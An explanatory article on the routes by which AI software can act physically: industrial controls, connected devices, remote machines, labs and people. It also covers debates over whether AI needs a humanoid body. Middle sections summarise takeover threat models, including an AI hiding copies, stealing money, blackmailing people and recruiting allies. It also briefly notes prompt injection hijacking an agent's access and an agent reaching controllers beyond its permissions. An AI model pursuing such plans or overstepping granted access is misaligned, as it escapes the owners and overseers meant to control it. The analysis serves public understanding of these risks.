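# Ways AI systems can act on the physical world without humanoid robots

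## What it takes for software to have a physical effect

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that takes in data and produces text, numbers or commands. It acts on the physical world when that output reaches a device that moves, heats, cuts or switches something, or a person willing to do so. Pumps, furnaces, cranes, door locks and cars all take commands from software, and many did so long before anyone thought of connecting them to an AI model. Most of the equipment that computers run today looks nothing like the humanoid robots that often come up in discussions of AI in the physical world. Humanoid robots are general-purpose machines of roughly human shape, meant to work in places built for people.

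An actuator is a device that turns a signal into a physical change, such as a motor, valve, heater or switch. A route is a chain from an AI system's output to a physical effect. Most routes end in an actuator, and some end in a person.

### A pump, from sensor to motor

The University of Kentucky's *Control Equipment* describes the equipment that usually controls a pump station in a town's water network. A transmitter measures the water pressure and sends a proportional electric current, between 4 and 20 milliamps, to a remote terminal unit, which is a small computer on the site. If the pressure has dropped too far, the unit sends a start signal. That signal is far too weak to turn a pump, so it works through a 110-volt control circuit, which closes heavy switchgear that puts 480 volts on the motor. A contact in the switchgear then signals to the unit that the pump is running, and the pressure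 transmitter shows whether the pressure has risen.

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards agency's handbook for such equipment, gives these steps general names. A sensor measures some property of the process. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, the set point, and works out a command. An actuator carries out the command, and the sensor measures again. This cycle is called a control loop, and the measurements that come back are feedback, which lets the system correct its next action. A household thermostat runs the same loop with a boiler in place of the pump.

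Some equipment runs without feedback, which engineers call open-loop control. The same waterworks controls its motorised pressure-reducing valves this way. A typical one covers a range of 30 to 300 pounds per square inch (psi) and takes 270 seconds to travel from one end to the other, so each second of motor time changes the pressure by 1 psi. To raise the pressure by 5 psi, the remote terminal unit runs the motor for five seconds. If the motor jams, the unit still sends the command, but the valve doesn't move. Operators find out only because the site also has pressure gauges and a sensor on the valve stem.

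An AI model can enter a loop like this by replacing the controller, or by changing the set point and leaving the controller in place. The second is much easier. NIST describes stacked loops in which the result of one supplies the target for the next, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. A language model that needs several seconds to answer is too slow to correct a valve every few milliseconds, but it could choose a new target pressure once an hour and leave the correcting to the small computer on site. Software can therefore have a physical effect by changing a single set point on a machine that accepts the change.

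The hardware also limits how quickly any command can take effect. In large water mains, the motors on control valves are geared so slowly that a valve can take ten minutes to open or close fully, whether a person or a program sends the command. The slow movement protects the pipes from pressure surges.

### The layers of a plant

A refinery or a power station contains many such loops, which people need to supervise. The computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment are called operational technology (OT), as opposed to office IT. An industrial control system (ICS) is the part of OT that runs a plant, a grid or a waterworks.

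Engineers usually describe a plant's computers as a stack of levels called the Purdue model. Level 0, at the bottom, contains the field devices, which are sensors and actuators. Level 1 contains the local controllers, above all the programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors by fixed rules. Level 2 contains the operator screens, where staff watch the process and change set points. In one of NIST's sample layouts, a control centre collects readings from distant sites every 5 or 60 seconds and sends back new set points as needed. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes its archive of past readings and its production software. Levels 4 and 5 are the office network.

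In December 2025 nine security agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA is the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure), which includes a table of where AI fits in this stack. According to the table, levels 0 to 3 typically use predictive models that learn from sensor data, for instance to spot a machine that is about to fail. Some modern PLCs run small models of this kind themselves. Large language models, the kind of AI most people have used, typically belong at the office levels, farthest from the physical equipment. So do AI agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps with software tools. Both may work on data exported from the plant. The table mixes established uses with potential ones, so it doesn't show what plants have installed.

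Office networks and physical equipment have also become more closely connected. Early OT was isolated from other networks and ran on proprietary protocols. NIST notes that low-cost standard networking has replaced much of this, leaving the equipment considerably less isolated. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, lists connections for operators to look for when they map their own plants, including remote access for vendors and contractors, cloud services, links to other utilities, and mobile and satellite connections. If a vendor's maintenance connection leads straight to the controllers, an outside command can reach them without passing through the higher layers of the stack.

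### Safety systems, manual controls and staff

Many hazardous processes have a safety system that can keep a bad command from causing an accident. This separate equipment has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches, and it shuts the process down when the process leaves safe limits. Traditionally it had no connection to the ordinary controls, so that a fault in one could not spread to the other. NIST reports that some newer designs let the two communicate. This is convenient for operators, but it seems to give up some of the protection that separation provided.

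Manual controls are cruder and in some ways stronger. The Kentucky pump station has a panel with a switch marked remote and local. Switching it to local locks out the remote terminal unit, so the pumps respond only to the push buttons on the panel. Someone at the panel can therefore stop any upstream software from controlling the pumps, however capable it is.

Running equipment by hand requires staff who know how. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may lose that skill, and they suggest training people to check AI output against separate instruments and their own senses. Water utilities were already worried about losing this skill before AI was involved. FlaWARN's *Back to Basics* (2022), advice for Florida water utilities, recommends having "old-timers" show newcomers how to run a plant manually and keeping the settings of a healthy plant on paper. The Australian Signals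 Directorate now tells operators to build the ability to disconnect vital OT from every other network while keeping the service going, and it expects this to force a return to manual processes. CISA wants plans that cover weeks to months of isolation, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*.

An accident in Missouri, which involved no AI and no attacker, shows what happens when these protections fail together. The Taum Sauk power plant pumps water up to a hilltop reservoir and later lets it run back down through turbines. In October 2005, staff found that the pipe holding the water-level sensors had come loose from the dam, making the readings too low. The *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), from the US energy regulator FERC, found that the owner, AmerenUE, responded by reprogramming the pumps to stop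 at a level two feet lower. Two backup sensors were meant to stop the pumps when they got wet, but they now sat higher than the lowest point of the wall, so water would spill over the dam before reaching them. The program had also been changed so that both sensors had to be wet before the pumps would stop.

Staff ran the plant from another site over telephone and microwave links. According to the Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse*, nobody was at the reservoir at night to see whether it was overfull. On the morning of 14 December, the pumps overfilled it. The water cut a gap about 656 feet (200 metres) wide in the dam, and the reservoir emptied within 25 minutes. The flood destroyed a park superintendent's home and caught motorists on the highway below.

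The controller had almost no intelligence, but it ran powerful pumps and was using an incorrect water level. One accident cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that software needs little intelligence to have a large physical effect.

### The routes

Industrial control systems are one of five routes that matter here.

| Route | What carries out the command | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Connected devices and vehicles | Motors, heaters, locks and brakes with a network link | A building controller finds a room too warm and signals a vent to let in more air |
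| Industrial control systems | Pumps, valves and breakers behind a PLC or similar computer | A remote terminal unit starts a waterworks pump |
| Remotely operated machines | A machine that follows an operator somewhere else | A Mars rover drives a route that an AI model planned |
| Automated laboratories | Pipetting robots, incubators, measuring instruments | A robot mixes samples according to a protocol that arrives as a file |
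| People | Someone an AI system hires, instructs or persuades | Control-room staff turn on a spare air conditioner after a heat warning |

For two drives of NASA's Perseverance rover in December 2025, engineers had Anthropic's Claude models do the route planning that human specialists normally do. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that the AI worked from the same images as the human planners and produced waypoints, fixed places where the rover takes up new instructions. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, so nobody on Earth, human or AI, can steer the rover around a rock as it comes up. As at the waterworks, a slow planner sets targets and a fast machine on site does the rest.

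The table includes people, whom control engineers have long counted as part of control systems. NIST treats some systems as OT even though their sensors aren't connected to any actuator. For example, an alarm reports a forced door, somebody reads the report, and a guard closes the loop by going to look. A person is also by far the most versatile thing at the end of any route, and the only one that can ask what the job is for and refuse to do it.

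### Granted, bought and seized access

An AI system can use a route to a physical effect only if it has access, meaning the ability to command an actuator. It can get access in three ways.

The owner of equipment can give an AI system access to it. For example, a company might install a model to run its cooling plant and decide what the model may control. The dangers are then mostly accidental. The model may become less accurate as conditions change, it may receive a false reading, or operators may stop checking it. CISA and its partners advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and to keep ordinary automation or manual operation available as a fallback. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in such plants. The owner can withdraw access at any time, but this prevents harm only if someone notices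 the problem soon enough.

An AI system can also buy access to machines as a service. For a fee, a laboratory runs an experiment, a workshop cuts a part, or a courier carries a box. The buyer doesn't control the machine directly, and the seller sees the order and can refuse it. This protects against misuse better when the seller can tell what the order is for, which is harder if the buyer splits the job among several firms.

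Seized access means commanding equipment without permission, for example through a stolen password or a software flaw. CISA and three other US agencies say in CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* that they know of incidents aimed at internet-connected operational technology (OT) in the United States. Seizing access need not take great skill. The summary in WaterISAC's *CISA Fact Sheet*, written for water utilities, adds that the intruders often use elementary techniques against badly protected equipment. Its first two recommendations are to take OT off the public internet and to change default passwords. An intruder who gets in may still be unable to steer a process to a chosen result. But no owner or seller has the chance to refuse, so the remaining barriers are network security and the protections inside the plant.

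The distinction matters because evidence about one kind of access reveals little about the others. For example, running a cooling system well for years does not prove that a model could break into a stranger's power station. One kind of access can also lead to another. Attackers can feed an AI system text that hijacks its behaviour (prompt injection) and so gain whatever access its owner had granted it. An AI agent might also use its legitimate access to an office network to reach controllers that nobody meant it to touch. This is one reason why CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI without a persistent connection back into the plant.

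### Three questions to keep apart

Arguments about AI and the physical world often run together three questions that have very different answers.

AI could cause a single physical effect through any of the five routes, and the Taum Sauk reservoir failure suggests that the effect can be large.

Another question is whether AI can do sustained and varied physical work. This requires much more: reliable feedback, many different actuators, and a way to cope when things break. The pumps in Missouri could lift water night after night, but no command to them could have refastened the loose sensor pipe to the dam, a repair that required a person on site with tools.

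The last purpose is to judge whether AI can do without people altogether. This is usually called self-sufficiency, meaning that AI systems could keep their own power, chips and machines going without human labour. Acting through people is ruled out here by definition, although it may be the best route for the other two purposes. For example, an AI system that can hire a thousand electricians has a great deal of physical reach but is not self-sufficient.

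The evidence on these questions varies in kind and quality. Theory can establish what control over a physical process requires, but not how often anyone achieves it. Systems already in service show what their owners trust software to do under conditions the owners chose. Experiments measure what a model can do in a known setting, which is usually more orderly than a working plant. Case reports of attacks show that an attack is possible, but not how common it is. Marketplace data can show whether people take jobs from AI agents. Cost figures help to compare a humanoid robot with the alternatives, but they go out of date quickly. There is nothing yet to observe about self-sufficiency, so the evidence consists largely of scenarios and models, whose reliability depends on their assumptions.

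## Arguments over whether a human-like body is needed

People were arguing about whether AI needs a body long before they had a capable model to connect to a machine. Some think software can't act on the physical world without human hands. Others reply that it can get people to do the physical work. Still others think AI will need its own machines, but that these needn't look like people.

### Software without hands

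In the Discover Magazine essay *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*, Munkittrick (2011) responded to warnings that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do the full range of things a human mind can, might go as far as removing the atmosphere. He asked how it could do so, and argued that every such warning assumes the AI can interact with the world beyond computers. His example was Skynet, the military AI of the Terminator films, which could attack only because people had put it on the network that controlled the nuclear weapons and had built robot soldiers linked to it. He thought that Skynet would have been unable to attack from a closed network, and that even if it had spread to every other computer, it would still have had no access to physical reality.

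Taken literally, this was already wrong in 2011, because computers had been starting pumps and opening valves for decades. Munkittrick's better argument was that technology needs people to keep it running, so an AI that launched all the nuclear weapons would destroy its own power supply. Tricking a few scientists wouldn't help much either, since they couldn't give it a factory whose whole supply chain runs without workers. This argument is about whether an AI could sustain itself without people, and it leaves open how much damage one could do while people are still around to run things.

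The journalist Timothy B. Lee made a more careful version of the case in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, published in Understanding AI in 2023. Lee accepts that AI may become much more intelligent than people, but he doubts that this would let it control the world, because control also takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and a rogue AI would start with none of them. He compares such an AI to the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in the 1930s that nuclear fission could make a bomb but couldn't build one in his garage. The Manhattan Project took tens of thousands of people and billions of dollars, and President Truman decided how to use the bomb.

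Lee thinks that people who expect an AI to talk humans into helping it misunderstand persuasion. People trust old friends more than strangers, and they find conversations in person more convincing than emails. An AI might trick some of them out of money or passwords, but a takeover would need co-conspirators who keep a secret from their families for months or years. It would also need people to keep the data centres running. Lee wrote that few robots could repair overhead power lines, replace failing servers or drive delivery trucks, and that the robots themselves break down and need people to fix them.

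Lee expected that list of jobs to shrink. He would find an AI takeover more plausible if robots came to do a large share of physical work, but he expected that shift to take decades, leaving time to change course. He advised keeping the computers that run critical equipment off the internet and being cautious about giving software control of vehicles and weapons.

Lee is less convincing on sabotage. He looked at three well-known cyberattacks on infrastructure and concluded that attacks 100 times as common and 10 times as damaging would still be a nuisance rather than a threat to humanity's survival. That may be right if the attacks come one at a time. But utilities share repair crews, and one that can recover from a single attack in a few hours may take far longer if all its neighbours need the same crews and spare parts.

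### Borrowed hands

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls it a major misconception that an AI would need robots to seize control. He argues that words, pictures and sounds, which are all it could produce without them, are enough. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan conquered by using words to get millions of others to fight, not by personal strength. Ord suggests that an AI might do something similar by hiding copies of itself on insecure computers, taking over millions more, stealing money through them, and then paying, blackmailing or persuading people to act for it. Human criminals have already done each of these things over the internet. Ord admits that the last step, from something like a powerful criminal gang to control of the world, is more speculative.

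The comparison with dictators partly counts against Lee's emphasis on meeting in person, because most of the people who carried out Stalin's orders never met him. But they did meet the party official or policeman who passed the orders on, and they knew what would happen if they refused. To command people in this way, an AI would first need an organisation to pass on and enforce its orders.

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, argues from the number of AIs that could run at once. He assumes an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do, but nothing more. Because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, he estimates that the developer could use the training computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is equal to roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.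 The copies could earn money, recruit human allies and operate machines remotely. The allies could buy land and rent servers in their own names. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks most people would worry about that, even though none of the attackers could come to Earth.

The comparison is a good answer to the idea that a remote enemy is harmless. But it relies on the assumption that the copies all share the same goal and can work together, which *Some thoughts on "AI could defeat all of us combined"* singles out for criticism. Karnofsky openly adopts this assumption as a premise because he is asking whether an attack could succeed, and he leaves the question of how likely one is for later.

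Lee replied to Karnofsky in the comments under his own article on Understanding AI. He argued that even an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million office workers couldn't simply build killer-robot factories. A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would figure out what they were making, and some would report it. A remote island would need a port and an airport first, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make small arms, but winning a global war takes heavier equipment.

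This is a good answer to the prospect of a secret army, but a weaker one to smaller jobs or jobs that look ordinary. One of Lee's readers pointed out that Amazon warehouse staff already follow a computer's packing instructions, and that drivers already follow directions from Google Maps. None of them needs to be loyal to the software or know what the errand is for. Lee called these examples good and interesting, but couldn't see how to get from traffic jams to world domination. The two sides disagree less than it sounds, because how much an AI could do through people seems to depend on how many it needs, for how long, and whether they can tell what the work is for.

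Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, address the same objection in "How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?", part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They also cite evidence that wasn't available to Ord. A language model inadvertently drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that didn't exist, and when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a chatbot model prone to flattery, many users demanded it back.

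The GPT-4o episode is a problem for Lee, who in 2023 found it hard to imagine software inspiring loyalty in many people. But complaining to a company and going to see a parade are easy and legal, and demand far less than the months of secret work he had in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligent AI might not need mass loyalty, because a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough. The argument about persuasion doesn't settle whether so few helpers would be enough, since that depends on biology and laboratories.

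An AI that intends to outlast the people who do physical work for it will also need another way to get that work done. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 forum post written to answer the objection that computers have no arms and legs, concedes this and describes automating the economy first as the hard part of killing humanity. One commenter replied that this concession undermines the post's argument, because if a hostile AI must use factories, drones and laboratories, people can guard those instead of limiting how intelligent AI becomes. This is roughly Lee's position, and it holds only as long as the guards can tell dangerous uses from profitable ones.

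### Machines that don't look like people

An AI that can't rely on people indefinitely needs machines. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that almost any competently designed machine would work. Binder reasons that to do every job a person can do from a computer, an AI would have to master real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require them. An AI with those skills could also run a machine if somebody gave it actuators.

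He doesn't think hardware is what holds robots back. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. But they couldn't see or think, so either engineers had to program every motion in advance, at great expense, or a person had to control the machine from a distance. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery in similar ways. Remote operation usually cost more than having a person do the work on site, so it made sense only where nobody could safely or practically go. Still, it shows that a machine with a competent controller can do skilled physical work even if it looks nothing like its operator.

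Binder makes a similar point about hands. Many amputees use a split-hook prosthesis, which consists of two rigid fingers on a cable and has no sense of touch. With it they farm, weld and do much else. Robot hands are already better than that, he argues, and a patient, intelligent controller can go far with simple parts. The machines may not need to grip tools at all, since a factory can mount the tool directly on the arm. Today's programming agents, after all, don't type on keyboards. The workforce he imagines consists mostly of factory arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on wheeled or other mobile bases. (His estimates that a robot could pay for itself in six weeks, and that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, depend on this step.)

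The remote manipulators are the best evidence here because they separate the machine from the skill. The skill in those cases came from human operators, who had spent their lives handling objects before they used a joystick. Someone with a split hook likewise still has an elbow, a shoulder and a good idea of how a fence post behaves. These examples establish that crude hands are enough for a good controller, but Binder's argument also depends on the assumption that AI will be a good controller, which they don't establish.

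### The case for human shape

Binder expects factories to change to suit the robots, but most places won't, and that is the best reason to build a humanoid. Friedman, writing about the humanoids that Elon Musk and several Chinese firms are building, points out that people made their surroundings to suit themselves. Tools fit human hands, a person of average height can reach most shelves, and cars and aeroplanes have seats for human bodies. An employer can also swap robots and people more easily if they are about the same size and shape.

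RethinkX's *Why will the humanoid form dominate rather than specialized robots* adds two arguments. The first is that developers can train a human-shaped robot on videos of people at work, or on recordings of people wearing sensors or steering the robot, whereas a machine with six legs and a drill would learn much less from them. The second is that once robots can download new skills, a general-purpose machine can move from job to job while a specialised one stands idle. Such a machine would offer what roboticists call "multipurpose mobile manipulation", which Quanta Magazine's *Why do humanoid robots still struggle with the small stuff* (2026) describes as the ability to go almost anywhere, including up stairs and through doors, and handle almost anything from a pallet to a light bulb.

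These arguments for humanoid robots are about cost and convenience. Their supporters can accept that a wheeled machine can move a pallet and still argue that buying one machine for a thousand jobs may be cheaper than buying a thousand machines and rebuilding the doorways. That could well be true of homes, old buildings and repair work, where the tasks vary from day to day and nobody will pay to rearrange everything.

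A humanoid gets this advantage only if it can do the jobs. Rodney Brooks, who has built humanoid robots since the 1990s and sold thousands of them to factories, doubts that the current ones will learn to. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he wrote that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. The usual robot hand is still either a suction cup or a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks has a commercial interest in the question, since his present company sells wheeled warehouse robots. He also describes how shipping firms moved towards soft packages, and how suction cups and packaging then improved together until no other method could pick up a parcel as quickly. In this case the surroundings did adapt to the machine, because enough parcels pass through a warehouse to make it worthwhile.

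Stairs and pavements can also be used to argue either for or against a human-like body. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* lists uneven sidewalks, slippery stairs and hurrying pedestrians among the things humanoids can't handle. Meanwhile, millions of other robots work on factory floors, and consumers buy tens of millions a year to vacuum rugs and mow lawns. Brooks predicts that within fifteen years, robots with wheels for feet, grippers for hands and one to three arms will be common, and that people will still call them humanoid.

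### Whether intelligence itself needs a body

The argument about training data is related to an older one about whether intelligence depends on having a body. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, held that human understanding rests on bodily skill that no set of rules can capture. Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that researchers should start with simple robots that sense and act in the real world, then work up to higher abilities. The idea goes back at least to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1948 that the sure way to build an intelligent machine was to replace a whole man part by part and let the result roam the countryside. He thought this was too hard for the technology of his day.

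These claims are about how intelligence develops. Whether an intelligent system needs a body to act is a separate question, because acting depends on having outputs that affect the world. A thermostat has such outputs despite having essentially no intelligence, and even a brilliant program could do nothing without them.

Large language models have seriously weakened the strong form of the developmental claim. They learned from text, with no experience of anything it describes, and Brooks admits that their success stunned him and most other researchers. Binder notes that AI models have since begun to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics and to write most of the code at the leading AI companies. A defender of Dreyfus could answer that people with bodies wrote the text. That is true and may explain why the training works, but the models themselves still have no bodies.

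A narrower claim, that dexterity needs experience of touch and force, may still hold. Ord notes that AI researchers had learned by the 1980s that chess is far easier to program than picking up an egg. Brooks thinks that robots trained only on video will miss most of what human hands do. When a reader brought up a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk, Brooks replied that manual work is different. Many factory workers, for instance, reach into spaces they can't see and pick out the right object by feel. He added that people without arms can't do factory jobs either unless somebody restructures the jobs. Binder is counting on that kind of restructuring, while the makers of humanoids say they can do without it.

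Even if Brooks is right about touch, a robot needs only a body with the right sensors, which could be a gripper bolted to a bench. Some tasks, such as choosing a new target pressure for a water main, require no dexterity.

### Two tanks and a valve

In control theory, the mathematics of steering physical processes, a system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. Braslavsky, in *Lecture 14*, loosely describes controllability as whether acting on a system's inputs can control its behaviour.

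Engineering students often learn this with water. In NYU's *Water Tank*, a laboratory exercise, a pump fills tank 1, tank 1 drains into tank 2, and tank 2 empties into a basin. A simplified version is enough to do the sums. Suppose that every minute half the water in tank 1 runs into tank 2, and half the water in tank 2 runs away. A valve adds *u* litres to tank 1 at the end of each minute. Then:

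- new tank 1 = ½ × old tank 1 + *u*
- new tank 2 = ½ × old tank 1 + ½ × old tank 2

The valve feeds only tank 1, but it can control the levels in both tanks. Letting in 40 litres in the first minute and 10 in the second takes the tanks from empty to 30 litres in tank 1 and 20 in tank 2. After the first minute, tank 1 holds 40 litres. During the second, 20 of these drain into tank 2, and the 10 new litres bring tank 1 up to 30.

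The rank test shows that this was not a coincidence. *B* is the immediate effect of one litre from the valve, which is 1 litre in tank 1 and none in tank 2, or (1, 0). *A* is the rule for how the tanks change in a minute when the valve is shut. Applying *A* to *B* gives *AB*, the effect of that litre a minute later, which is (½, ½). The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that can be chosen so that none can be made up from the others. The matrix with columns *B* and *AB* has rank 2, the same as the number of tanks, because neither column is a multiple of the other. Combining the two columns in the right amounts can therefore produce any pair of levels. For a system with *n* quantities, the columns run from *B* and *AB* up to *A* applied *n* − 1 times to *B*, and the rank must be *n*. Caltech's *State Feedback*, a textbook chapter, gives the equivalent test for one input,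 which is that the matrix must be invertible.

If the valve feeds only tank 2, *B* becomes (0, 1) and *AB* becomes (0, ½). *AB* is half of *B*, so the rank is 1. The first entry of both is zero because no water flows back up to tank 1. If tank 1 starts with 30 litres, it will have 15 after a minute and 7.5 after two, no matter how the valve is set or how intelligent its controller is.

Passing the test promises less than it may seem to. With the valve back on tank 1, the levels after the first two minutes look like this if the controller then tries to hold tank 1 steady:

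| End of minute | Litres let in | Tank 1 | Tank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 15 | 30 | 25 |
| 4 | 15 | 30 | 27.5 |

The controller brought the tanks to 30 and 20 but couldn't hold them there. Tank 2's next level depends only on the water already in the tanks, so no valve setting could have kept it from rising to 25. In this setup, one valve can hold the tanks steady only at equal levels. Lund University's *Linear Systems* (2019) mentions the ability to make any state an equilibrium as a possible definition of controllability, but notes that engineers don't use it. Holding 30 and 20 would take another actuator, in this case a drain that removes 5 litres a minute from tank 2. Students make a similar change in a University of Notre Dame laboratory exercise, going from controlling two levels with one pump to controlling them with two.

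Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese warn in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* that the test also assumes unrestricted control and an accurate model. Suppose the target is 10 litres in tank 1 and 40 in tank 2. Reaching it in two minutes requires letting in 80 litres and then removing 30, which an inlet valve can't do. Letting in 160 litres at once and waiting four minutes works, but tank 1 would overflow if it held only 100 litres. A better planner would let in 40, 80, 50 and 30 litres in successive minutes and then shut the valve for three, which reaches the target without putting more than 100 litres in either tank.

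Intelligence helps by finding ways to use a connection that a simpler controller would miss, but it can't make up for a missing connection. The equations describe the pipes and the position of the valve, so they are the same whether a thermostat, a language model or a humanoid robot sets the valve.

A mobile body can change the equations that describe a system. If the only valve feeds tank 2, for example, a person can carry a bucket to tank 1 or fit a second valve there. A humanoid might do the same, as might a wheeled robot with an arm or a plumber hired by an AI. This seems to be the soundest theoretical reason to want a general-purpose body, and it applies mainly to repairs and to jobs nobody foresaw when installing the equipment.

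A controller needs sensors as much as it needs valves. Friedland's *Controllability and Observability* describes a system of four quantities in which the input affects only two. The measured output depends on one of those two and on a third quantity that the input can't change, so the controller can't detect everything it alters. At Taum Sauk, the pumps had full control of the reservoir, but the sensors had come loose and didn't show what the pumps were doing to it.

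### What theory leaves open

Lee and Karnofsky could agree on all of this mathematics and still disagree about AI, because the rank test takes *A* and *B* as given. It doesn't show how many real valves have a network connection, how many of those a stranger could access, or how many plants have a worker nearby who would notice the level rising and shut off the pump. It also doesn't describe people, who can refuse an instruction they followed the day before.

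It also does not address skill. The planner that never let either tank go over 100 litres had an exact model of how they drained. An AI system that breaks into an unfamiliar plant would have to work out how the equipment behaves from manuals, sensor readings and trial and error, and some of its errors would set off alarms. Researchers have to measure how well current models can do this, using real equipment or good simulations of it.

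## Plants, buildings, vehicles and drones that AI already runs

Some owners have given AI systems control of working equipment, and a few have published the results. The most detailed accounts come from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, which first used AI to control cooling in Google's data centres and later tried the same approach in other people's buildings.

### Google's data centres

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which a data centre has to remove with fans, pumps, cooling towers and water chillers. In 2016 Google and DeepMind built a system that advised operators on how to do this with less energy. According to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers*, the system's neural networks forecast the temperature and pressure over the next hour to avoid suggestions that would push the data centre beyond its operating limits. The system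 cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. Staff still vetted each suggestion and made the changes themselves.

Google's data centre operators learned some good habits from the AI's advice, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that following the advice took too much work, and that the operators asked whether Google could get the same savings without their involvement. By August 2018 the software was sending commands directly to the cooling equipment in several data centres.

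Every five minutes, the cloud-based software collects readings from thousands of sensors. Its networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use, and it picks the one that uses the least energy within safety limits set by the operators. It then sends the settings to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own limits before applying them.

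Google's software also estimates a confidence level for each possible action and discards those with low confidence. If the AI still breaks a safety limit, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes. Operators can turn off AI control at any time, which returns the plant to the ordinary rules that ran it before.

The energy needed for each unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. This figure and the 40% from 2016 measure slightly different things, so comparing them doesn't establish that direct control did worse. Google had also deliberately kept the new system within a narrower range of settings, giving up some savings for safety. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, was impressed that the software had learned to use winter weather to make the water colder than normal, which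 saved energy elsewhere. All these figures come from Google, which had an obvious interest in reporting good results.

### Trials in two commercial buildings

Google data centres have the advantage of more expert staff and steadier demand for cooling than ordinary buildings, where demand changes as people come and go. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind and Google worked with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls, to run the chillers at two ordinary sites. One was a university campus, and the other housed shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

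Reinforcement learning trains software by scoring the results of its actions. Here, the less energy the chiller plant used, the better the score. Every five minutes the software read 50 measurements, including temperatures, water flow and which machines were running. It then chose 12 settings. Some were set points, such as the temperature of the chilled water, and others switched equipment on or off. People who knew the plants had given it 59 limits on the settings it could choose and 24 on what the sensors should read afterwards.

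To choose, the software generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed the first group of limits. Several neural networks, trained separately on the same data, predicted the energy use and the later sensor readings for each combination. Where the networks disagreed, the software treated the prediction as uncertain. It kept a combination only if

predicted reading + *α* × uncertainty ≤ limit

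where *α* sets how cautious it is. (For a minimum, such as a lowest safe flow, the test runs the other way.) Among the survivors it usually picked the one with the lowest value of predicted energy plus *α* times its uncertainty.

Suppose that the water must stay at or below 48°F, that *α* is 1, and that only three combinations are on offer. The numbers are invented:

| Combination | Water temperature | Power |
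|---|---|---|
| A | 46 ± 1°F | 200 ± 5 kW |
| B | 47.5 ± 1°F | 180 ± 5 kW |
| C | 47 ± 0.5°F | 190 ± 20 kW |

B uses the least power, but the software discards it because the water might reach 48.5°F. C appears to use less power than A, but with the uncertainty added, C comes to 210 kW and A to 205 kW, so the software picks A. Occasionally it explores instead, favouring options with uncertain predictions, in this case C, because trying them produces useful data. The software retrained its networks every day on all the data collected up to then.

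According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the software handed control back to the building's existing rules if no combination was safe. The building's control system also had safety checks and could change a command before passing it to the machines.

Luo and colleagues tested the software against Trane's ordinary rules for three months at each site, alternating between them daily. They excluded the first two hours after each changeover, so that one controller's effects wouldn't be counted as the other's, and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The software used 13% less energy than the rules in the mixed-use building and 9% less on the campus. It kept to the comfort limits about as often as the rules did. Both sometimes missed the limits, partly because people had set some of them too tight for either controller to meet.

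This is better evidence than Google's figures for its own data centres because it includes a proper comparison. Trane had also tuned its rules before the trial, so the gain over an average building may be larger. But both trials took place in the milder months between seasons, and the software saved least on hot days with heavy demand, when the machines were running near full capacity and there was little left to adjust.

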